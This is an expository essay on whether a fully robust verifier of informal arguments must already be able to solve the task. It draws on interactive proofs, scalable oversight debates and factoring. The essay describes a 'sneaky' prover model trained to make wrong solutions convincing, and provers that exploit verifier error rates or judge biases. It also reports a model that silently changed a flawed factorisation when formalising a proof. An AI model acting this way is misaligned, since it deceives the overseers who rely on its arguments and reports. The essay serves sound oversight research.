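# Must a Fully Robust Verifier of Informal Arguments Already Be Able to Solve the Task?

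## What a verifier is asked to do with an informal argument

In complexity theory and AI oversight research, a verifier decides whether to accept an answer based on an argument that someone else supplies. Most people assume that this is easier than finding the answer, since a reader can often follow a proof she could never have written. That assumption is less safe when whoever wrote the argument wants it accepted whether or not the answer is right.

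A *task* is a set of questions, each with a right answer. A *solver* is a person or system that finds the right answer without receiving an argument for it. A *prover* supplies an argument for an answer, and a *verifier* reads the question, the answer and the argument, then accepts or rejects. A mathematician who proves a theorem and then writes up the proof is first a solver and then a prover. But a prover need not have solved anything, because it can argue for an answer that it picked at random or knows to be false.

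The journal referee is a familiar verifier. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who was little known in his field, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a 55-page argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), the referee report came back in three weeks and called the result a landmark. Leading number theorists had already extended the main tool Zhang needed, but the extension was "not flexible enough", as Peter Sarnak puts it in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang’s Spectacular Mathematical Journey*, and Zhang made it flexible. The field could therefore check in weeks a proof that its leading researchers had not found, even though they had most of the tools they needed. The check was still provisional. Goldston (2013), in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, reported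 that several experts had verified the proof with high confidence, but still expected a probation of a few months while others looked for errors.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, built an AI counterpart at OpenAI using grade-school mathematics. A larger language model wrote solutions in prose, a smaller model estimated whether each solution's answer was correct, and people also judged solutions under time limits. The researchers prompted the larger model to play either a "helpful" role, rewarded for solutions that were correct and convincing, or a "sneaky" role, rewarded for solutions that were convincing and wrong. The sneaky model was thus trained to pass off wrong solutions as correct, which nobody supposes Zhang was trying to do with the *Annals*. As its training went on, people judged its solutions less accurately.

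### Completeness and soundness

The verifier's verdict on question x, proposed answer a and argument w is V(x, a, w), which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The right answer to x is f(x), and we assume for simplicity that each question has only one. A good verifier has to meet two conditions.

- *Completeness*: for every question x there is some argument w such that V(x, f(x), w) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every question x, every answer a other than f(x), and every argument w, V(x, a, w) = 0.

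The verifier must accept at least one argument for every right answer and no argument for a wrong answer. These conditions come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali, Charles Rackoff and László Babai pioneered in the 1980s. The theory describes how one machine can convince another of something the second lacks the resources to decide for itself. The classical version tolerates a tiny probability of error and deals with yes-or-no questions, but *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) points out that it extends easily to claims of the form f(x) = y.

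Completeness requires only one acceptable argument per question, though it may be hard to find, while soundness applies to every possible argument. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restates both conditions in terms of classification. Completeness becomes the *possibility* of perfect recall, meaning that with the right prover the verifier accepts every true case. Soundness becomes a *guarantee* of perfect precision, meaning that everything the verifier accepts is true, whatever the prover does.

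Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, because no wrong answer gets past it, and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless because they give right and wrong answers the same verdict.

A verifier can also technically satisfy the definition while ignoring the argument. For a single question whose answer is 17, the rule "accept 17, reject anything else" is both complete and sound. Anil and colleagues found a version of this problem in games where provers and verifiers learn by playing against each other. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose the constant rule that gives the right verdict, whatever the prover sends. They call this the "trivial verifier". Requiring one rule V for the whole task, fixed before any question arrives, prevents this. Even then, anyone who can solve the task can verify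 answers without using the arguments, by computing f(x) and comparing it with a.

Soundness in this sense concerns answers, so a verifier that accepts a flawed argument for a correct answer has not violated it. Kim and Lee (2026) use the same convention in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the true one. They also object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, which requires the prover to be right on every question. The objection seems fair, since a model can fail at some problems and still give checkable proofs for the others.

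### What full robustness adds

A *fully robust verifier* is complete, and sound against every argument that any prover could write. People usually assess a verifier by running it on a sample of arguments and reporting how often it was right, which doesn't establish soundness against every argument. The reported accuracy applies to arguments like those in the sample, and may be a very poor guide to the verifier's accuracy on an argument that someone selected *because* it passes.

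Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the plausible but wrong arguments that a model writes. It would do very well on a test set of these arguments. But a prover could write ten thousand of them, try each on a copy of the verifier, and submit one that passed. If the errors are independent, the chance that the copy rejects all ten thousand is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The verifier's error rate on the test set has not changed, but it is now wrong about nearly every argument it actually receives.

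*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) bounds the probability of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows, without averaging over claims. It contrasts this with language models used as judges, which agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge wrote them. Average agreement hides these biases, and a prover can exploit them.

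Weaker guarantees are common. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes cryptographic *argument systems*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing time. Kirchner and colleagues restrict the sneaky prover to the same family of models as the helpful one. They reasonably argue that the verifier only needs to withstand the kind of system whose answers it will judge. They also say it is unrealistic to expect any verifier, whether a model or a person, to be perfectly robust. A verifier is *partly robust* if it is sound only up to some error rate or only against some provers.

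### The generator–verifier gap

The *generator–verifier gap* is the difference between the resources (hours of work, money or steps of computation) needed to produce a right answer and those needed to check one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give the example of a conference schedule. Building one that suits every speaker and every room is tedious, but comparing two entries takes a moment. The schedule fails if the same person gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15. Accepting a schedule takes more work than rejecting a bad one. If a schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates one, an organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the fault, so one passed check is weak evidence that the schedule works.

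The example also shows that the size of the gap depends on how reliable the check has to be. Skimming a proof takes almost no effort but catches few errors. When people say that verification is easy, they often have in mind a competent reader and an honest author. The effort required may be quite different for a reader who must not be fooled by anything a clever, dishonest author could write.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that exceed the overseer's abilities. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to determine which laws a company has violated, based on hundreds of pages of records. Training requires knowing whether each answer was right. If the overseer can find out only by working through the records and the law herself, she must do the model's job in order to train it. Many proposed methods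 try to avoid this by having models produce material that makes judging easier, such as critiques of an answer or a debate between two models defending opposing answers. According to Kirchner and colleagues, many of these methods share the hypothesis that telling right answers from wrong ones is easier than producing right ones. If it is no easier, only an overseer as capable as the system can check its answers.

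The overseer also can't count on a cooperative prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* observes that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the truth, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

### Formal proofs and informal arguments

Formal proofs already have a verifier that takes little compute and withstands hostile provers. A *formal proof* is a text in an artificial language with fixed rules for what may follow from what. A proof assistant such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, checks every step against those rules and accepts the proof only if all the steps conform. The check doesn't require knowing whether the theorem is true. Unless the checker has a bug, a prover gains nothing by searching for a persuasive wrong proof, because persuasiveness doesn't affect the verdict.

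Mathematicians turn to computer proof checkers when they cannot verify a written proof by reading it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, referees at the *Annals* could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

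An *informal argument* is an argument in ordinary or mathematical prose, with no fixed rules by which a machine could check every step. Nearly all published mathematics takes this form, as do legal opinions and medical diagnoses. Authors leave out what they expect the reader to be able to fill in. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 expert referees grade 39 proofs that four AI systems had written for ten research problems. The referees repeatedly found that the proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some asserted a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Human authors also write "by standard arguments", often with good reason. A harmless omission and a fatal one can look identical on the page, so the reader may have to do the missing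 work to tell them apart.

That work takes a lot of effort and is easy to get wrong. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first believed its model's attempt at one problem from the project's earlier batch was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside experts looked at it. In the project's third batch, released in October 2026, a wrong solution could score below zero, the score for a blank page. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

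Translating an informal argument into Lean may not reveal whether the original argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that same argument in Lean, the model silently substituted the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The formal proof was valid, but Lean's verdict did not reveal the error in the argument the user wanted checked.

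Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can decide in every case. That result concerns all possible texts and does not show how hard any particular paper is to translate.

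Much AI-written mathematics has not been formally checked. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, that 719 remain published, and that Lean has checked the main result of fewer than half of those. People will have to read the manuscripts Lean has not checked. Arguments outside mathematics and programming usually have no formal version to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) claims that verifiers which are sound, efficient and able to withstand a generator trained against them exist today only where formal rules apply, as in proof checking, program execution and games. This claim covers only existing verifiers, so it leaves open whether anyone could build a better one for prose.

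According to one argument, nobody could build a useful verifier of informal arguments that is fully robust, meaning that it rejects every plausible argument for a wrong answer. Informal arguments have no rules to settle their steps, so such a verifier seems to need some independent way to determine that the answer is wrong, and therefore must already have the right one. If that is correct, the verifier can already solve the task, and checking is no easier than solving.

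## The argument that a robust verifier must already know the answer

This argument has no canonical statement. Parts of it appear in online discussions among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. One discussion followed Jan Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposed that people need not solve alignment once and for all, because they could build an AI system that helps them find better solutions. The plan requires them to recognise good research that they could not have done themselves. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) compares these people to a client who hires an expert. The expert can deliver work that looks right to the client while concealing its problems, and johnswentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work.

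### The four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. On a hard question, some wrong answer has an argument that looks as good as any correct argument for the right answer, at least to a reader who does not know which answer is right.
2. A fully robust verifier rejects every such argument for a wrong answer, and accepts some correct argument for the right one.
3. Appearance does not separate the arguments it rejects from the one it accepts, so only knowledge of the right answer can.
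4. Anyone who has that knowledge can solve the task.

Robust checking therefore requires at least everything that solving requires. It can't require much more, since a solver can check an answer by comparing it with its own. So the generator–verifier gap is zero, apart from the work of reading and comparing.

Premise 2 restates the definition of full robustness, so it need not hold for a partly robust verifier. Kirchner and colleagues had a partly robust verifier in mind, which could accept a clever wrong argument from a stronger model and still meet their standard.

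The word "any" in premise 1 matters, because completeness only requires the verifier to accept at least one argument for each right answer. Suppose a theorem has a half-page proof that appeals to a picture and a twenty-page proof that spells out every case, and a dishonest prover can convincingly imitate only the half-page one. A verifier that rejects all half-page proofs and accepts the twenty-page one is both complete and sound. To rule this out, premise 1 has to claim that even the most checkable correct argument has a convincing imitation, which is much stronger than the familiar claim that people fall for bad arguments.

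If premise 1 is true in this strong form, part of premise 3 follows by a short proof. Let L(x, a, w) be everything the reader in premise 1 can take from the question x, the answer a and the argument w. By premise 1, for every correct argument w for the right answer f(x), there is an argument w′ for a wrong answer a′ such that L(x, f(x), w) = L(x, a′, w′). A verifier whose verdict depends only on L must accept both arguments or reject both. If it accepts both in any such pair, it is unsound. If it rejects both in every pair, it accepts no correct argument and is incomplete. A fully robust verifier must therefore use something the reader does not have.

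The proof does not show that this something is the right answer. A referee who spends three weeks on a manuscript notices things that someone reading it in an afternoon would miss, and she may reject it for an error on page 31 without knowing whether the theorem is true. Premise 3 needs a separate defence against cases like this.

### Plausible to whom?

The short form of the argument is that a verifier which rejects every plausible wrong argument must know the answer. If "plausible" means that the verifier itself would accept the argument, then premise 1 is false of a fully robust verifier by definition, because no argument for a wrong answer is plausible to it. This leaves only the truism that a verifier which accepts wrong arguments isn't robust.

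The reader in premise 1 must therefore be someone else, such as a competent person who has not solved the problem. How long she reads matters. If she has five minutes, premise 1 is true of almost any hard question, but a verifier could do better than her by reading for a week, so premise 3 is false. If she has unlimited time, she may solve the problem, and then she is no longer a reader who does not know the answer.

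The argument needs a reader between these extremes, who has made every check she can short of solving the problem and still can't tell the correct argument from its imitation. Premise 3 is hard to deny for that reader. But premise 1 now means that no check short of solving the problem would expose the imitation, which is very nearly the conclusion. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular task has to show that this is true of the task, and cases of clever people accepting bad arguments are not enough. OpenAI's early confidence in its model's attempt at a First Proof problem, for example, shows that capable readers can mistake a wrong proof for a right one, but not that only someone with a right proof could have found the error.

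### The strongest case

The argument works best when the prover supplies a bare answer followed by filler. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a total takes about as much work as finding it. A prover might write, "I added the columns from right to left, carried where necessary, and went over the total twice." These words fit every possible total equally well, so premise 1 is literally true here, and the verifier has to decide from the question and the total alone.

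Quicker checks exist, but a dishonest prover can get a wrong total past them. Someone who checks the total by casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9, will catch most accidental slips. A prover who knows this can add 9 to the right total and pass. A longer argument that lists every carry doesn't help much, because checking each column takes the same work as adding it.

Multiple-choice questions show how checking an answer is linked to finding it. Suppose students in a pharmacology exam must choose which of four enzymes a drug inhibits. A prover can write the same paragraph for each, changing only the enzyme's name: the drug resembles the molecule on which this enzyme normally acts, so it occupies the enzyme's active site and blocks the reaction. To a reader who knows no pharmacology, the four paragraphs are equally good. A verifier that accepts only the paragraph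 for the right enzyme has the knowledge that the question tests. A student could answer correctly by submitting all four paragraphs to this verifier and choosing the enzyme in the one it accepted. This search takes at most four verdicts, but it would be much longer for a task with an enormous number of possible answers.

The example depends on the verifier accepting the filler when the answer is right, and completeness does not require that. A verifier could reject all four paragraphs because none gives any evidence, and accept only an argument that reports how active each enzyme was with and without the drug. It would not need to know the answer before reading the measurements. But a dishonest prover can make up measurements. If the verifier cannot check them, the invented report looks as good as the honest one, and premise 1 is true again. So whether the argument holds depends on what evidence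 an honest prover could offer and whether a dishonest one could fake it.

Even a bare answer doesn't always require the verifier to do the solver's work. Wei also gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but a completed grid is easy to check. A wrong grid either changes a printed digit or repeats a digit in some row, column or box, and the verifier can find either fault without having solved the puzzle. The argument is therefore strongest when the prose contains no useful information and the answer itself doesn't make checking easier.

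### Whether a verifier must work for any input

Another 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues against the common belief that checking is easier than solving. People often get this belief from the theory of NP problems, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts think that some of these are hard to solve. The post objects that this comparison covers only problems selected for being easy to check. Its counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

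The first reply under the post compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but you need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches. The commenter didn't think this was an obstacle in practice, since a customer who receives a borderline pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can say "try again".

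A defender of the example answered that verification is hard mainly because "the verifier must work for any input", not because of borderline cases. Those inputs include ones from an adversary looking for cases that fool both the verifier and the person relying on it. Being able to ask for another attempt doesn't protect a customer who doesn't realise the first has a problem. The requirement to work for any input is the soundness condition, and it is the part of the 2022 exchanges closest to the argument about robust verifiers.

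But a sound verifier only has to reject every bad input. It may also reject good ones, so it doesn't have to decide every case correctly. For the halting example, one commenter suggested accepting a program only if it contains no loops or recursive calls. This rule rejects most useful programs, including many that halt, but it never accepts one that runs forever. Someone who only has to produce a program that halts can easily write one that passes. Another commenter argued that if a program's behaviour isn't obvious, the customer can send it back. Sending back unclear submissions works only if some good submissions have a form that a dishonest prover can't imitate, and under premise 1, none do. Programs without loops or recursion have such a form. Informal arguments would need something comparable, and nobody has an equally simple rule for prose.

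The halting example also changes the task, as another commenter objected. In an NP problem, "generate" means finding a solution to a given problem, but in the halting example it means finding a problem that has a given solution, since the program's author may choose any program that halts. If the task is to decide whether a given program halts, a general-purpose solver is as impossible as a general-purpose verifier. The verifier might have an advantage, because the prover can say how many steps the program takes to stop, and the verifier can run it for that long. Without that number, a solver running the program never knows whether to keep waiting. This advantage applies only to programs that halt, because no algorithm can check a comparable argument for every program that runs forever.

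Several people in the discussion pointed out that verifying normally means checking an argument for a claim, but the prover in the halting example supplies a program and no argument. The program is another bare answer. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* deals with a checker that does receive something to check. It formalizes the popular belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements someone else has supplied.

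One commenter pointed out that, for a fixed set of questions, verification need never be harder than solving if we may choose what counts as a proof, since the proof can be an empty string and the verifier can solve the question itself. The generator–verifier gap therefore can't be negative. The argument about robust verifiers also requires that the gap can't be positive, and the halting example gives no reason to believe that.

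Requiring a verifier to work for any input has two other consequences that are easy to confuse with the need to know the answer. First, it makes soundness hard to establish by testing. Aniva, Sun and colleagues similarly argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* that a finite set of tests cannot distinguish correct code from merely plausible code. A verifier may still be sound against every input without knowing any answers in advance, as the proof assistant Lean is if it has no bugs. Second, some answers are themselves claims about every possibility. One commenter's example is the claim that a plan contains no secretly encoded message. An honest prover can show someone the whole plan without making it easy to confirm that nothing is hidden in it. Premise 1 is quite credible here, because it is hard to think of an argument that an honest prover could give and a dishonest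 one could not copy.

The participants also disagreed about what standard a verifier should meet. The defender of the halting example wrote that if missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. Someone replied that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. I think the reply is correct about the gap between checking and solving. Demanding perfection makes checking harder, but we can only tell whether it has become as hard as solving if we hold the solver to the same standard, and a mathematician who must be certain of her own proof also has to check it.

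### Counting persuasive proposals

The discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment* includes an attempt to quantify premise 1. One critic of Leike's plan had objected that if people select alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they automatically also select proposals that fool the reviewer, even if no author intends this. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay about the plan, accordingly begins with evaluation problems that could arise even when the AI systems are not actively working against people.

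Another commenter then supposed that a proposal is a string of 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of plain text. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones are correct. These figures are illustrative guesses. If they were right, a system that picked a promising proposal at random would get a correct one about once in 10³⁰ attempts. To find correct proposals reliably, it would need another 100 bits of selection, each of which halves the remaining candidates without losing the correct ones. Selecting further for appearance can't supply these bits, because all 2²⁰⁰ proposals already look good.

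A similar version replaces the guesses with a general rule. The commenter who proposed it claims that adding any complicated constraint to a large space of candidates leaves exponentially fewer of them. If the space is all ten-page documents that an evaluator would judge to be good alignment proposals, requiring them to actually be good is such a constraint, so only a tiny fraction would remain.

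The main reply was that this counting argument applies equally to human authors. Most possible documents that would persuade a reviewer are wrong, whether a person or a machine writes them, so the argument seems to imply that nearly everything a person writes in order to look good will be persuasive and bad. The commenter who made this reply called this conclusion "kind of true and kind of not true", and complained that the argument gives the same result however clever the evaluator is. The commenter thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to people with no conscience and to ask how well others could supervise them.

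The reply is right that we can't predict what a reviewer will receive just by counting possible documents. Suppose one in ten of an author's proposals is correct and promising, one in ten is wrong but promising, and the reviewer rejects the rest. Half of the proposals that pass are then correct, whether the number of possible wrong documents that would have passed is 2²⁰⁰ or 2²⁰⁰⁰, because the author never writes most of them. The count predicts the reviewer's error rate only if the author picks roughly at random from everything that looks promising.

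Defenders of the count answered that human authors' advantage does not come from the reviewer's skill. A person writing a proposal can observe some of her own thinking and judge whether to trust it. Readers can sometimes judge her thinking too, since it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. They argued that an AI system may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a humanly readable train of thought than to follow one. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but their authors are unlikely to have selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. A reviewer who does well with human proposals may therefore be relying on the authors' good intentions.

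The outcome of Leike's plan depends on how an actual AI system would generate its proposals, which the count doesn't measure. A fully robust verifier has a harder job, because it must not rely on the author at all. A single persuasive wrong proposal can defeat a verifier that judges by appearance, so the exact number and the reply about human authors matter little here. But the count supports only premise 1, and only for the reviewer whose judgement defines what looks promising. It doesn't show what a better verifier would need in order to reject the wrong proposals, so it doesn't show that the verifier would need to know the right one.

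The number of promising proposals also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. Another participant guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals, right or wrong, might pass the quick checks used in training an AI system, 2²⁵⁰ might convince the alignment researcher Paul Christiano after a day's thought, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ are correct, only about one in 10¹⁵ of those that still convince him after five years would be right. The commenter assumed that people can always find the truth eventually, and concluded that the central point still held. But on these figures the extra reading eliminates nearly all the wrong proposals, and nobody has shown that the reader must find the correct solution to eliminate them. An opponent of the count, also without measurements, expected that with long evaluations and well-informed critics, doing good work would rapidly become easier than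 fooling the evaluator.

### How the tasks differ

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which he has sometimes summarised as "verification is easier than generation". These claims are different, since checking a proof may take a specialist three weeks and still be far easier than finding it. One participant in the discussion of Leike's post made this distinction, arguing that showing recognition is not trivial does not show that it is as hard as generation. Many of the examples of undetected errors show only that recognition is not trivial, but the argument about robust verifiers requires it to be as hard as generation.

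The participants broadly agreed that the gap varies between subjects. One said that it is very large in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, even without formal statements of the theorems. In other subjects, this person said, everything depends on complicated judgements, and evaluating an idea may not be much easier than having it, with alignment somewhere in the middle. A critic attributed the variation to the precise, robust definitions in mathematics and physics, which alignment still lacks. The reply was that people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one.

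A third commenter was less optimistic about recognition, arguing that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography suggests. Formalising the arguments only moves the problem, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal definitions match the concepts people care about. Readers can look for counterarguments, but these may have hidden flaws too, and it is unclear when the search can safely stop. This is a good reason to expect convincing wrong arguments in such subjects. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, since a reader who failed to find a flaw might have found it with more time or a better method, without first learning the answer.

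### Which premise each reply denies

One can deny premise 4 by appealing to the difficulty of search. A verifier may determine which answer is right, in the sense that it would accept only that one, even when finding that answer among all the candidates is infeasible. A sceptic in the discussion of Leike's post argued that the difficulty of search matters little in designing ciphers such as AES, because most of the effort goes into learning to recognise a good cipher.

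Another reply is to deny premise 3 while granting that wrong arguments can look as good as correct ones at first. To reject an argument, a verifier may need only to find a false premise or a step that does not follow, which it can do without knowing whether the conclusion is true. Proposals to check arguments one step at a time also challenge premise 1, since an argument that is convincing as a whole may contain a step that is visibly wrong when examined alone. Other proposals rely on a critic to point out the flaw. These also challenge premise 3, because the verifier can use what the critic finds to reject the argument, provided that the critic can find the flaw with reasonable effort.

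People who settle for a partly robust verifier need not dispute premises 1, 3 or 4. They deny that a useful verifier must satisfy premise 2. Leike, for example, cared much more about rejecting bad proposals than about recognising every good one.

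## Determining the answer and being able to find it

Premise 4, that anyone who knows the right answer can solve the task, may be false even though a fully robust verifier's rule determines that answer. Someone who has the verifier but no prover still has to find an argument that the verifier accepts, which may take far more work than checking one.

### Turning a verifier into a solver

Someone with a fully robust verifier can always find the answer to a question x by exhaustive search. Call an answer together with its argument a submission, and suppose that every submission is a string of n bits, with n large enough for an acceptable argument to fit. The searcher runs the verifier on each of the 2ⁿ possible strings in turn and stops at the first one it accepts. Completeness guarantees that the verifier accepts at least one string, and soundness guarantees that any submission it accepts states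 the right answer, f(x). If one check takes time c, the search takes time at most 2ⁿ × c.

So premise 4 is true if the amount of computation doesn't matter. But the conclusion of the argument about robust verifiers is that checking is no easier than solving, and the search only proves that solving takes at most 2ⁿ times as much computation as checking. A submission of about 200 words takes up 10,000 bits, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹⁰, which is more checks than anyone could run.

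The searcher can do much better if she has a good way of generating candidates. If a fraction p of the submissions she tries are acceptable, she needs about 1/p checks on average, however long the submissions are. Leike relied on this in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He thought it mattered little if reviewers rejected some good proposals, because an AI system could use more compute to write more proposals. He added that if people never accepted a bad proposal, training a model on their judgements should in principle be enough for his plan, though he thought it unlikely that people could judge so well. That training would be a practical form of the search, with the reviewers as the verifier.

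The search depends on the verifier being sound against every string. A low error rate is not enough, just as it would not protect the verifier from a prover who tries thousands of arguments. If one submission in a billion is correct and would be accepted, but the verifier wrongly accepts one in a million, the searcher will find about a thousand accepted wrong answers for each right one.

The pharmacology student who submits the same paragraph for each of four enzymes is doing a very short version of this search. If there are A possible answers, and the verifier judges bare answers or accepts any right answer accompanied by the same filler, the search takes at most A checks. A yes-or-no question takes only one, since rejecting "yes" means that "no" is right. When A is small, the generator–verifier gap almost vanishes and premise 4 is true for practical purposes.

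The gap can be large only when the prover sends information that a searcher couldn't quickly guess. This information has to be in the argument when there are few possible answers, but it can be in the answer itself when answers are long, as with a completed sudoku grid. A long answer doesn't guarantee a gap, though, because some long answers are easy to compute, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers.

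Search also takes much less computation when the verifier can check unfinished submissions. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generator that writes a string one symbol at a time. In its simplest example, the generator writes random bits and the only acceptable string is all zeros. If the string has 20 bits and the verifier checks only complete strings, the generator has to produce about 21 million bits on average. If the verifier can check after each bit whether the string can still become acceptable, the average falls to 40 bits.

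But that verifier has a much harder job than checking whether the pages so far are correct. It would have to determine whether *some* continuation of a half-written proof proves the theorem. A mathematician who could always do this could write the proof herself by testing each possible next symbol. Premise 4 is true of her, but completeness and soundness don't require a verifier to have this ability.

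### Factoring

A verifier's rule can determine an answer without containing it in any usable form. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The rule is to multiply the two proposed numbers and compare the result with the number in the question. Only 83 and 97 pass, but neither appears in the rule, which works for any other number too. If a prover answers 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms it. Someone without the answer can divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed at the 23rd prime, which is 83.

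The factors can also serve as an argument for a shorter answer. Suppose the question is whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 89. If the prover says only "yes", the verifier has to work out the answer itself, but if the prover adds "83 divides it", the verifier can check with a single division. Complexity theorists call such extra information a *certificate*. A verifier that could judge answers to questions like this without certificates could also factor numbers. It could test whether the lower half of the range contains a factor, keep whichever half contains one, and repeat. Seven tests would be enough to find 83.

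Solving takes at most 23 divisions, but someone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49 doesn't need to try any primes. That difference equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The size of the gap therefore depends on the best method of solving, which may be far better than exhaustive search and which people may not have discovered.

The method matters a great deal for larger numbers. The RSA encryption system uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can break the encryption. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored a 260-digit challenge number called RSA-260. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints both primes, so anyone with a computer can check them with one multiplication. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), finding them took about 4,900 GPU-days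 (days of work by a single graphics processor), which Lu valued at about $414,000. Trial division would have meant trying roughly 10¹²⁷ primes. Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, that avoids nearly all of this work.

The record before RSA-260, set in 2020, was a 250-digit number that took 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Also in September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reported factoring RSA-896, which has 896 bits to RSA-260's 862. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026), the computation took about 30 GPU-years. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the recommended minimum size for RSA keys, would take roughly 10¹⁰ times the effort of RSA-260 by Cook's estimate, but checking the factors would still take one multiplication.

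Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard. In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast factoring algorithm, but unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術 全球網絡安全或受威脅 新模型延遲推出惹猜測* (2026) reported that neither company had published one that others could check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November didn't concern RSA. A quantum computer could also remove most of the difficulty. The quantum computing company Alice & Bob estimates that a machine with 22,593 of its "cat" qubits could factor a 2,048-bit key in 3.14 days, although UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that nobody has such a machine.

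Either development would let us factor numbers with far less computation, but the verifier would still check factors by multiplying them and would be as sound as before. So to tell how large the gap is, we have to know what solvers can do as well as how the verifier works.

### What P ≠ NP would guarantee

The same question arises in complexity theory for all tasks whose answers a computer can check efficiently. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are equal. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes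 the intuitive version of P = NP as the idea that everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable. This is premise 4 restricted to verifiers that are efficient programs, with "can solve" meaning "can solve in polynomial time".

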